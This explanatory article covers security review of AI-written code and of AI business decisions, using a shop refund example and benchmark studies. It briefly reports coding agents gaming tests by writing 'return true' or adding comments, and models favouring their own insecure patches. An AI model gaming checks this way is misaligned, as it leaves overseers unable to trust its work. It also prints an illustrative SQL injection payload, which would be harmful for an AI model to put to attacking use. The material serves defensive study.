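# Security review and oversight of AI-generated code and of business decisions made by AI

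## Code review, business rules and decisions made by AI

In code review, a person or tool other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it enters the main version. Programmers use it to catch mistakes and security flaws. They also use it to spread knowledge within a team, train newcomers and control what goes into the product, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The practice developed for code written by people, at human speed.

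Language models now write much of the code that companies ship. All of it counts as AI-written code, whether a person accepted a model's suggestions line by line or an AI system submitted a finished change. Some companies also let AI systems make business decisions, such as granting a refund or changing a customer's record. Engineers and security specialists therefore disagree about whether security checks should stay on the code or move to the business rules that the code and the AI systems have to follow.

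### From prompt to production

A change usually begins with a request, such as a web shop developer asking a coding agent to "let customers ask for a refund from their order page". A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits files, runs tests and submits changes with little human input. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out and the result goes back to the model, until the task counts as complete. The agent has only the request, the project's files and the output of its tools to work from. If only a manager knows the shop's refund policy, the agent has to guess it.

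The agent runs the project's tests while it works. A test feeds the program a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, so tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. When the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misreading of the request can end up in both.

The next step is static analysis, which automatically searches source code for known faulty patterns without running it. On GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code, this step is largely automatic. According to GitHub, when its own agent, Copilot, writes code, a static-analysis tool named CodeQL examines it, a second check compares newly added third-party packages with a list of known problems, and a third looks for passwords and keys left in the text. None of these three security checks covers the shop's refund policy. Another AI tool then reviews the change, and the agent tries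 to fix any problems found. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) says the checks run by default, but a project's administrators can switch them off. GitHub later extended the security checks to agents built on other firms' models, according to its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026).

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before anyone merges it into the main version of the code. The reviewer may be a person, a tool or both. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, use the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases where one AI system contributed the code and another reviewed it, but they note that a person may also have looked at the change without leaving a trace in their data. GitHub requires a person to approve Copilot's own pull requests. Copilot cannot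 approve or merge them, and the developer who set the task cannot approve them either. GitHub's rules cover only Copilot, and other teams have dropped human review altogether.

A human reviewer reads the changed lines and may know things that no file contains, such as that the shop stopped refunding gift cards last spring. But reviewers have limited time, and people disagree about how much AI-written code still gets a careful reading. After approval, someone merges the change and the company deploys it to customers. Logs then record every request and payment, but only someone who knows the rule that a wrong payment broke will notice the error.

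### A shop with three refund rules

Suppose the shop has three rules about refunds: it never refunds more than the customer paid, it refunds only to the original card, and a second person must approve any refund over $200. These are business rules, which are rules specific to one organisation or application about who may do what, to which object and in which state.

The shop can go wrong without any of those rules coming into it. Customers can search their own orders by product name, and the code builds the search by pasting the customer's text into a command in SQL, the language in which programs query databases:

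```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'ana' AND product = '[text]'
```

Ana is a customer, and the programmer expects her to type `lamp`. If she types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` instead, her first quotation mark closes the product name early and the rest of her text becomes part of the command:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'ana' AND product = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since "a" always equals "a", the condition is true for every row in the table, and Ana receives everybody's orders. This is called SQL injection. The American non-profit MITRE works through a nearly identical case in *CWE-89*, an entry in its dictionary of software weaknesses. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which sends the customer's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as data.

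SQL injection is a generic vulnerability, a security flaw that one can recognise without knowing what the application is for. A static-analysis tool can trace text from where a user enters it to where the database executes it, and warn if nothing on the way makes it safe. MITRE notes that such tools often find the flaw. They also miss some cases, for instance when the text passes through a custom function they cannot analyse, and they raise false alarms when they fail to recognise a proper safeguard.

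The refund function that the agent wrote is a different matter. Reduced to its steps, it reads:

```
refund(order_number, amount):
    order = find_order(order_number)
    if amount > order.paid - order.already_refunded: reject
    if amount > 200: hold for a second person
    pay(order.original_card, amount)
```

The lookup in the first step uses a parameterised query, so SQL injection fails. All three rules seem to be present, but the function doesn't check that the order belongs to the customer who is logged in. If Ana, whose order is number 10482, changes the number in her request to 10483, the shop refunds a stranger. The money goes to the stranger's card, as the second rule requires, so Ana gains nothing. But she can count upwards through the order numbers and make the shop repay people who never asked for a refund and who keep the goods. Large orders are hardly an obstacle, because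 three requests for $200 each will refund a $600 order in full without the second person hearing of it.

This is a business-logic vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break a business rule through otherwise legitimate operations. Each of Ana's requests comes from a logged-in customer, uses a function the shop offers, contains no odd characters and gets the normal reply, and nothing crashes. The only problem is Ana's relation to the order, and the shop never wrote down the rule about that because it seemed obvious.

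MITRE's *CWE-639*, the dictionary's entry for this kind of missing ownership check, includes an example that contrasts the two flaws. A program fetches an invoice with a parameterised query, which protects it from SQL injection, but it displays any invoice whose number the user supplies. The programmer assumed that users would pick from the on-screen list of their own invoices, but an attacker can bypass the list and send the number of someone else's invoice.

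The same thing happens in real products. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) describes a case in Graylog, a log management program. Users with a read-only role were supposed to be able to create access tokens, credentials that let a program act in someone's name, only for their own accounts. A request for a new token specified the token's intended owner, but the faulty code checked the permissions of the person making the request instead of the owner. A read-only user who learned an administrator's public user number could therefore obtain a token with the administrator's powers, and the server returned the same success message as for a legitimate request.

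Testing for such flaws requires an oracle, the software-testing term for a mechanism that decides whether a violation has occurred. A crash is often enough to detect a memory error, but for these flaws somebody has to know the rule before an oracle can be built. For Graylog, Yang and colleagues built one that reconstructs who made the request and who owns the new token. It reports a violation only when an unauthorised user has obtained a working token for someone else.

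The rule also has to be exact. A specification is a written, checkable statement of what a program or agent must and must not do. The shop's third rule does not yet qualify, because it is unclear whether the $200 limit applies to each refund or to all refunds on an order. The agent applied it to each refund, so the $600 order gets past the limit. A test based on the same reading would pass.

Specialists disagree on what counts as a business-logic vulnerability. Yang and colleagues sort flaws by how specific the broken rule is to the application, from memory errors, through misuse of databases and file systems, to violations of the application's own policy. They put the Graylog case in the last group. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, a grouping in the same dictionary, also includes the missing ownership check. OWASP's *Business logic vulnerability*, a page from a non-profit that publishes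 guidance on web security, uses a narrower definition. It distinguishes business-logic problems from broken or missing access control and criticizes the use of the label for whatever scanners cannot find. Its examples include transactions over $2,000 that no person reviews, which the shop's third rule also forbids, but above a different amount. Under OWASP's definition, Ana's trick with the order number would probably count as an access-control flaw, and only her way around the second approver as a business-logic flaw. Different studies' counts of business-logic flaws can therefore differ because of their definitions alone. The definition above follows the broader usage.

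The boundary also affects what tools can detect. An older guide, OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, states that a vulnerability scanner cannot detect this type of flaw. MITRE's grouping says more mildly that such issues "might not be easily detectable" by automatic analysis, because nothing in the code looks like an error. Yet MITRE's *CWE-639* entry rates the effectiveness of static analysis against missing ownership checks as "High", while claiming only that it finds "some instances". MITRE's two statements are compatible if the ownership rule is less specific to each application than it looks. No tool could guess the $200 limit, but almost every application with user accounts needs the ownership rule, so a tool can search for records that the program fetches by a number from the user without later comparing them with the user's identity.

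### Written rules and run-time decisions

People use "business logic that AI controls" in two senses. In the first, as in the refund function, an AI system wrote the rule into code. The code applies the same steps to every request, and the fault is in the code, so a reviewer can open the file and look for the missing line. The reviewer may well overlook it, and AI authorship can make the search harder. The security consultancy SRLabs argues in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* that AI-written code often comes without an explanation of intent that any person stands behind, so reviewers must first work out what the change was for.

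Now suppose that the shop replaces its refund form with a business agent, an AI system that makes or carries out business decisions through tools. A customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked. The model reads the message, looks up the order, decides on a $60 refund and calls the refund tool. A reviewer can still check the code for the tool and its connection to the model, but no line of that code sets the refund for a cracked lamp at $60. The model decides the amount when it runs, in response to words that the customer chose, and it may decide differently for the next customer with the same lamp. The reviewer can also read the shop's instructions to the model, but these only record what the shop wants and don't guarantee what the model will do.

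The shop can put some of its rules back into ordinary code with an action check, a program outside the model that allows, blocks or holds an agent's proposed action under fixed rules. Such a check suits the rules on the maximum amount, the original card and the $200 limit, but it isn't suited to judging whether the lamp was really cracked. When the check holds a $350 refund for a second person, that person sees a recommendation from a system that is usually right and may approve it with little thought. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking.

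Both senses can apply to the same product, for example when a coding agent wrote the refund tool that the business agent calls.

### Three versions of the claim

Practitioners defend one strong and two weaker versions of the claim that security checks should move from code to business rules. Agarwal and colleagues gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and forum threads on code review and analysed a sample of 3,100. In the sample, some people would hand review to AI entirely, some would have reviewers audit the intent of a change instead of its lines, and some would keep human sign-off only for risky changes. Agarwal and colleagues treat this material as argument because it includes vendors' advocacy and may include text written by language models.

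The strong version is that checks on business rules should replace code review. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, reports that a team at the software company StrongDM works this way, under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write and rerun the code until it satisfies them. Ankit, in *How to Kill the Code Review*, predicts that code review will end in 2026, though the editor who published the essay added that he had not reached that point himself. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that once people accept code with little or no reading, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check that it does what they meant. At the shop, nobody would read the refund function. Someone would write a scenario in which Ana asks for a refund on a stranger's order and must be refused, and the change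 would go live once every scenario passed.

Under addition, the team keeps code review and adds checks on business rules. SRLabs proposes this for changes that affect authorisation, identity, payments or policy. The team would write down the rules that must always hold, add at least one test of something the program must refuse, and find a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output. The shop would probably catch Ana's trick, but each change would take more human time.

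In the third version, tools read the code and people shift most of their attention to what the change is for, what could go wrong and who answers for it. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) recommends something similar, in which the code's author supplies tests and other evidence that the change works, and review then concerns "risk, intent, and accountability". A new colour for the order page might go through on automated checks alone, while people would review the refund function at length, focusing mostly on its rules. Unlike replacement, this version lets a person read the code whenever the risk seems to call for it.

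These versions apply to code that an AI system wrote. The strong version mostly does not apply to a business agent's run-time decisions, because no code states those decisions, so there is none for a reviewer to stop reading. The open question for such decisions is whether checks on actions, or people who approve them, stop bad refunds without blocking too many good ones.

### What could settle it

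Arguments can show what must be true for each version to hold, but not how often it is true. Tests of the code that models write can help measure that. If models seldom produce SQL injection flaws but often omit the check on who owns an order, the case for moving attention to the rules is stronger. Experiments on people measure whether a reviewer notices the missing check and whether a second approver resists a confident recommendation. Tests of automated tools show how much of the reading and rule-checking a machine can take over, at least for flaws the testers already know.

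Repository records and surveys show what teams do with AI-written code, but seldom why. For run-time decisions, the evidence comes from trials of business agents, which count how often an agent breaks a written policy, and from tests of action checks, which count both the violations stopped and the legitimate requests refused. There are also incidents and published vulnerabilities, many of which have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. These show that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, but not how often, because nobody publishes the flaws that reviewers caught before the merge.

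## The arguments for and against moving the checks

The first argument for moving security checks from code to business rules is that reviewers don't have enough time. Suppose a company produces 100 changes a week and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each, or about 33 hours in total. If coding agents triple the number of changes and the company raises its reviewer time by half, to 50 hours, each change gets 10 minutes. If the reviewers still spend 20 minutes on each change they read, the company merges half of the changes unread.

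The argument for moving the checks is that people should review something that grows more slowly than code, because the number of code changes grows faster than the number of people who can judge them, and hurried reviewers miss more than careful ones. Business rules grow more slowly, since the shop will still have only a few refund rules however often an agent rewrites the refund function.

SRLabs accepts the premises. It describes security as a verification process limited by people's time, and it expects teams short of that time to focus on closing items instead of reducing risk. But it doesn't conclude that anyone should stop reading code, because the findings of every other check need the same experts' time. Its example is a report by the AI company Anthropic, which had validated more than 500 serious flaws that its model Claude found in open-source software. On a security mailing list,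 Joe Malcolm pointed out that none of the report's three example flaws seemed to have a CVE, and that two of the fixes weren't in any release at the time.

A simpler reply is that the company can divide the review hours unevenly. If 30 of the 300 changes touch payments or permissions, it can give each of those 40 minutes and still have nearly 7 minutes for each of the others. All these figures are invented, and the only way to find out how close real teams are to them is to check repository records.

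### Intent that nobody wrote down

SRLabs's second argument is based on its point that often no person can explain AI-written code. This matters most where a program enforces policy, such as on permissions, quotas or payments, because code there can look correct and be wrong. SRLabs concludes that people must own the statement of intent. It adds that if a company lets AI tools write the logic and then treats other AI tools' findings as decisions, its process refers only to itself.

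For changes to sensitive logic, SRLabs would require the written rules, refusal test and independent explanation from its version of "addition". Its other controls protect the experts' time. The team works on a finding only if it comes with a small input that reproduces the problem, a failing test, or an argument showing how untrusted input can reach a sensitive action. The team also removes duplicates and caps the number of findings per pull request. AI may help to map the system, but people decide how severe a problem is. At the shop, the team would not work on a warning about "possible missing authorisation" in the refund function until a person or tool showed Ana's request going through for order 10483. SRLabs sells security audits, and it gives no measurements of how well these controls work.

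One objection is that people leave intent unwritten too. Even before the shop used any agents, nobody there had written down that customers may refund only their own orders. This suggests the problem is less specific to AI, but it also gives more reason to write rules down.

A small experiment shows how much a written rule can matter to an AI reviewer. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one error in each of five functions and asked Claude to review them. In the first attempt, short descriptions inside the code happened to state the conventions that the functions broke, and Claude was comparing the code with those descriptions. After Zietsman replaced them with neutral ones, Claude missed in all five runs that one function interpolated interest rates linearly, where bond markets use a logarithmic method. It still caught three of the other four errors every time,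 because they were evident from the code itself.

### Decisions that leave no code

The third argument is that a business agent's run-time decisions, such as the $60 refund for the cracked lamp, don't appear in any code, so checks on them have to look at what the agent does.

McCarthy writes that much of the software StrongDM's team builds contains AI agents, and that pass or fail no longer described how that software behaved. The team now estimates what fraction of runs through its scenarios would probably satisfy the user, often using a language model as the judge. It runs thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Drive, where a mistake harms nobody.

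The share of satisfied users is a poor measure of security, though, because if 99% of runs end well, an attacker will look for the other 1% and repeat it. The code around the model also still needs review. The refund tool, the login page and any action check are ordinary programs, and if the refund tool doesn't check whose order it is refunding, the model's good judgement about lamps won't protect the stranger who placed it. Decisions made at run time are a strong reason to add new checks, but they give hardly any reason to drop the old ones.

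### Aitel and Geer on system behaviour

Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, expect people's attention to move "from code inspection to system behavior" as AI takes over more of the search for bugs. They give three reasons. First, a flaw in the code is only a potential danger until an attacker can reach it, so someone has to study the whole system to know whether it matters. Second, some flaws can't be traced to a single line of code. Spectre, disclosed in 2018, leaked secrets through a combination of software and processor features that each worked as intended. Third, bugs may be so dense that finding and removing them one by one achieves little, as when there are 6,000 of them rather than six.

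None of this is a proposal to stop reading code. Aitel and Geer want continuous monitoring by AI, and records of which models, prompts and data produced a program. They also worry that people won't be able to understand why an autonomous system classified something as a bug, which is as much a problem for behaviour checks as for code review.

In June 2025, they wrote that models could not hold enough of a large program in view to match even an average human reader, and that judging whether an attacker could really exploit a flaw was firmly beyond them. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (February 2026) described AI tools that increasingly find unknown flaws, even in programs that human experts or heavy automated testing had already checked. If machines read code that well, people are freer to concentrate on its behaviour. But machine code reading also becomes more valuable, so the progress since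 2025 is a better argument for moving people's attention than for abandoning code checks.

### Why the code still matters

A program enforces its business rules through code, so a generic vulnerability can get around all of them. If the shop's search box allows SQL injection, Ana can read everyone's orders without touching the refund function. If the database also accepts a second command in the same text and lets the search function make changes, she can raise the recorded payment on her own order to $5,000 and collect it in refunds of $200. Each refund follows the rules as the function applies them, and a scenario that tests those rules with accurate data will pass.

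This argument depends on generic flaws still being common in AI-written code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* cites studies that found more security problems in AI-written code than in code written by people. Supporters of moving the checks can reply that parameterised queries and static analysis deal with such flaws, so no person has to look for them, though this keeps the code checks and only automates them.

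Code is also the fullest record of what a program will do, because it determines every path through the program, while a scenario tries only one. McCarthy's agents at first passed narrow tests by writing `return true`, which a reader of the code would spot at once. The team responded by keeping scenarios outside the code base so that the agents couldn't write code to fit them, but the hidden scenarios still cover only what somebody thought of. Older figures also support reading code. According to the trade publication LeadDev, Capers Jones found in 2008 that formal inspections discovered 60–65% of latent defects and most forms of testing about 30%. Those inspections were slow, organised readings of code that people had written, so the figures are weak evidence of what a ten-minute look at a pull request would catch.

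The record shows what the program will do but not what it should do, so a reader who doesn't know that the $200 limit covers the whole order will approve the refund function. Still, when something goes wrong, it helps if a person has read the program. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM, which makes security infrastructure, inverts how responsibility for software is assigned, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this.

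The last argument for keeping code checks is that AI review is now cheap. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid an average of 12 to 25 cents per review of a short program, and each review took about 30 to 75 seconds. At that price, reviewing the 300 weekly changes would cost well under $100, though real changes are often longer. However, checking the tools' findings takes scarce expert time. SRLabs' *enhancing our code audits with ai* puts false positives at about 80% of AI findings in the firm's audits. If an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each finding, identifying each real flaw takes an average of 75 minutes.

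### Replacing or adding, in numbers

An invented example shows when replacing code checks with checks on business rules would work better. Suppose AI-written code contains 100 flaws, 70 generic and 30 in the business logic. Code checks catch 80% of the generic flaws and 10% of the business-logic flaws. Checks on business rules catch 10% of the generic flaws and 70% of the business-logic flaws.

| Checks in use | Generic flaws missed (of 70) | Business-logic flaws missed (of 30) | Total missed |
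|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks only | 14 | 27 | 41 |
| Business-rule checks only | 63 | 9 | 72 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 12.6 | 8.1 | about 21 |

The bottom row comes from multiplying the miss rates. Code checks miss 20% of generic flaws and rule checks miss 90%, so together they miss 18%, or 12.6 of the 70.

Replacing code checks with rule checks looks better as business-logic flaws become more common. If *b* is their share of all flaws, code checks miss 0.2(1 − *b*) + 0.9*b* of the total and rule checks miss 0.9(1 − *b*) + 0.3*b*. The two are equal when *b* is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%, and rule checks alone miss fewer flaws than code checks alone only above that share. Adding rule checks to code checks catches more than either alone at any share, as long as the company can pay for both.

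The threshold depends on the catch rates. If half of the rules stay unwritten and rule checks catch only 35% of business-logic flaws, it rises to about 74%. A shortage of reviewers lowers it. If people do all the code checks and half of the changes go in unread, code checks miss 70.5 of the original 100 flaws, almost as many as the 72 that rule checks miss. The capacity argument is strong in this case. But static analysis doesn't slow down when the number of changes triples, and combining rule checks with code checks leaves only about 46 flaws even when half of the changes go unread. The example counts every flaw as equally harmful, and how often tools catch business-logic flaws still has to be measured.

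In the table, independence means that a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more likely. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the value of combining methods depends on how good each one is and on how far their results depend on each other. Dependence matters little in this example because the two checks are good at different things. Even if their misses overlapped as much as possible, they would together miss 23 flaws instead of 21. Dependence matters far more when the checks are similar. Two AI reviewers that each catch 60% of flaws would both miss 16 in 100 if their misses were independent, and 40 if they always missed the same ones.

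### When the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots

A model may omit a safeguard because much of the code it learned from omits it. If the same model, or one trained on similar code, reviews the result, it may overlook the omission for the same reason. The flaws left in a model's code are also the ones it failed to avoid, so a reviewer's success rate on flaws in general can overstate its success rate on these. If the code checks in the table caught only 50% of the generic flaws, they would miss 62 flaws on their own and about 40 when combined with the rule checks.

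Several studies confirm that models tend to make the same mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance allowed. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents built on various models. They ran the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. On 429 of these at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Even so, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

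*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when a single model had written all five. Stronger models may not fail more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often.

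All of this concerns models that produce answers, but recognising a flaw can be easier than avoiding it. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave five models 89 pieces of their own code, each with a flaw that a mathematical solver had confirmed. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%) when asked to look for vulnerabilities. The flaws were generic, and the result is close to the 80% in the table, which suggests that a shared blind spot is often only partial. But every piece was vulnerable, so the test did not measure false alarms. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose code checker they used.

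In one study, review by a different model helped when the reviewer was the stronger programmer. Xiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and submitted the final version. Claude's review of its own drafts repaired three programs and broke three, so its pass rate stayed at 91.4%. GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts raised their pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5%, while Claude's review of the same drafts raised it to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired three and broke 13. These were contest problems, however, and a reviewer that only comments on code can't break it directly.

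*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to measuring the overlap between reviewers. The experiment used 30 texts and programs produced by Claude, with 150 errors planted in them. A review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. The mixed pair would have found about 96 if the two models' misses had been independent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Only a third of the material was code, and Song did not manually check the automatic matching used to decide which errors each review had found.

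Some failures of AI review don't depend on what the model can see. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge their own patches to be safer and more correct, and approve insecure ones more readily. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Haiku, a small Claude model, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high-effort setting and had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A second model would add little in those cases, but a rule that blocks any change with a named, unresolved defect might help. The rule would also block good changes, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judge correct code to violate its requirements.

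Switching to a different AI reviewer does not help when none of the models can detect that a rule has been broken. Zietsman gave four AI reviewers five more functions, each of which broke a published convention in some trade, and ran every review five times. One function accepted a code for the external cause of an injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which medical coding guidelines forbid, and all four reviewers missed the error in every run. Another swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude's reviews stated five times that the swapped figures were the official ones. Scenarios prepared in advance caught every error, but their author knew where the errors were. A shop's private refund policy is even harder to check because it is not in any model's training data. Someone at the shop has to supply the $200 limit and say what it covers.

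## Tests of the code that AI systems write

A secure-coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that a model can solve safely or unsafely, with tests that tell the two apart. One task could ask for the shop's refund function, without mentioning attacks. After the coding agent finishes, a functional test would log in as Ana, request a refund on her own order and check that the money arrives. A security test would then, as Ana, request a refund on order 10483 and check whether the shop pays. The agent would see neither test, for the same reason that McCarthy's team hid its scenarios from its agents.

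Good benchmarks run both functional and security tests on every program, and report the share that passes both alongside the share that passes the functional tests. With functional tests alone, the refund function would count as a success even though its missing ownership check allows Ana's trick. Security tests alone aren't enough either, because an empty function that refuses every request would pass them.

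### Single functions

In early tests, AI systems wrote a few lines of code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot, then a code-completion tool, prompts chosen to elicit known security weaknesses. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports that about 40% of the completions were vulnerable. The figure applies to those prompts and to a model that is now five years old.

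Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) uses a similar method. Veracode judged the solutions with a static-analysis scanner that it sells. In each of the 80 tasks, a model completes one function, in one of four programming languages, where a careless solution would contain one of four generic vulnerabilities. Over 150 models have taken the test, and 55% of their solutions were secure. The rate was high for SQL injection (82%) and weak encryption (86%), but low for cross-site scripting (15%), where text from one user runs as a program in another user's browser, and log injection (13%), where a user can forge entries in a program's log. Each vulnerability had 20 tasks, so the four rates should average 55%, but they average 49%, and Veracode doesn't explain the difference.

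Veracode reports that scores have barely changed in two years, except that some of OpenAI's reasoning models reached 70–72%. It checked whether the code was syntactically valid but not whether it worked. The scanner looks for only four generic flaws, so the results don't measure whether the code follows business rules.

### Real vulnerabilities at three scales

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested code by attacking the running program instead of using a scanner. They built 150 scenarios around vulnerabilities that had existed in real software. Of the scenarios, 115 come from public CVEs, and security experts wrote the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code.

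Each scenario yields three tasks. In the function task, the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw (a median of 94 lines). In the file task, it rewrites the whole files containing those functions (480 lines). In the repository task, it rebuilds a large part of the project, or all of a small one (2,480 lines). The task descriptions cover only what the code has to do.

In one scenario, a program attaches storage drives by running a system command. The agent's code can give the system the drive's path as a separate argument or insert it into a line of text that the system interprets. With the second method, a user who stores the path `/data; echo hello` makes the server run an extra command. At the file scale, four of the six models wrote code that kept the path separate. The other two wrote code that inserted it into the text, and their code passed the same 12 functional tests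 despite this flaw.

Wu and colleagues rewrote the tests they took from an earlier collection of CVEs because many of the tests only searched the source text, and an agent could pass some of them by adding a comment. The new tests had to accept the repaired program and reject the vulnerable one, even when the text of the repair was pasted into the vulnerable program as comments. Six agents then each attempted all 450 tasks once, with no internet access and nobody to answer questions. The table gives the results in percent.

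| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Function tasks, both | File tasks, both | Repository tasks, both | Both at all three scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 17.3 | 22.0 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 15.3 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
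| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 19.3 | 2.0 |

"Both" means the program works and is secure. The last column counts scenarios instead of tasks. Claude Fable 5 wrote 410 working programs, of which 113 were secure. Someone who checked only that the other 297 worked would have shipped vulnerable code.

Every model produced fewer working programs as the tasks grew, but the effect on security varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on repositories than on functions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse. Wu and colleagues write that the share of programs that are both working and secure is flat or rising for every model, but their figures for DeepSeek contradict this. DeepSeek's share fell mostly because more of its programs didn't work. In the 75 scenarios where its programs worked at all three scales, 24.0% of the functions and 26.7% of the repositories were secure.

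Taking more turns (steps such as reading a file or running a command) did not make the result safer. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns and secured the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many turns and secured fewer tasks. Six models are too few to separate the effect of turns from the models' general ability. But at a given scale, each model also took about as many turns on its secure programs as on its vulnerable ones, except that Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 took more turns on their secure repositories.

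The models often failed on the same tasks. All six failed on 252 of the 450 tasks, whereas if their successes had been independent, all six would have failed on only about 107. Some of this overlap arises because some tasks are harder than others. But choosing the best of the six programs for each task would have secured 198 tasks, compared with 113 for the best single model, so the models have partly different strengths.

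### Policies that nobody stated

Wu and colleagues also grouped the weaknesses by what the defence requires. The models did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts worked and were secure. The defence is usually a check within the code being written, such as whether a list is empty, and careful programmers include it without thinking about attackers. The models did worst where the defence is a policy that the description never states. Only 3 of 126 attempts stopped the server from fetching things it should not fetch for a user, and only 1 of 144 withheld the data it should have.

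One of the tasks about withholding data comes from syft, a program that lists the components inside a piece of software. Users often publish these lists. Syft's settings include a cryptographic key and its password, and the agent had to write the nine lines that define them, including the labels under which syft prints them. The description explained that this group of settings appears in syft's diagnostic output and in the published list, and it left the choice of labels open. In simplified form, all six models wrote:

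```
Key        yaml:"key"        json:"key"
Password   yaml:"password"   json:"password"
```

The reference solution is:

```
Key        yaml:"-"          json:"-"
Password   yaml:"-"          json:"-"
```

The dash means that syft still loads the setting but never prints it. GLM-5.3 looked at how the neighbouring settings were labelled and did the same. Its program passed all 11 functional tests but failed five of the six security tests, because the password appeared in both outputs. Claude Fable 5 ran the program to confirm that the settings appeared in both outputs. None of the models mentioned that one of the values was a password.

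The description said that the settings appear in both places, which may have steered them towards the leak. The rule is also less private than the phrase "unstated policy" suggests, because any security reviewer knows that a program should not publish passwords. A benchmark that leaves policy out of its descriptions can't fairly test for private rules such as the shop's $200 limit.

For access control, 18.3% of attempts worked and were secure, so "almost never secured" is wrong there too. The figure was 19.8% for missing ownership checks, the flaw behind Ana's trick, and 19.4% for SQL injection. Each figure rests on only seven or eight scenarios, but they don't support the idea that models have mastered generic flaws and now fail mainly on rules. Veracode's 82% for SQL injection seems to support it. The gap between 82% and 19.4% shows how much results depend on the choice of tasks, since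 Wu and colleagues deliberately picked CVEs with long repairs in large projects.

When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. The share rose by about 16 percentage points for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, but by only one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So a good part of the insecurity came from prompts that didn't ask for secure code. But the added sentence hardly helped keep programs from exposing data they should withhold or reaching places they should not.

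Some of the authors belong to the team that makes Qwen3.8-Max, which wrote most of the tests and descriptions and was also one of the models tested. It ranked in the middle, and experts reviewed what it had written. A larger complication is that models may have memorized the public code used in the tests. In a sample of failed attempts, the experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the public project's original code, including its vulnerability.

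### Flaws that spread from nearby code

An agent that adds missing code to an existing program can also copy a flaw from code it has just read. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the task the same and changing only how secure the surrounding code was.

In the first experiment, agents built small web applications from scratch in 96 tasks. The project folder held either no other applications or up to five finished ones, which were all secure or all insecure. The agents didn't need the finished applications for their tasks, but insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Insecure applications made little difference when their flaws were of a kind that couldn't occur in the new application.

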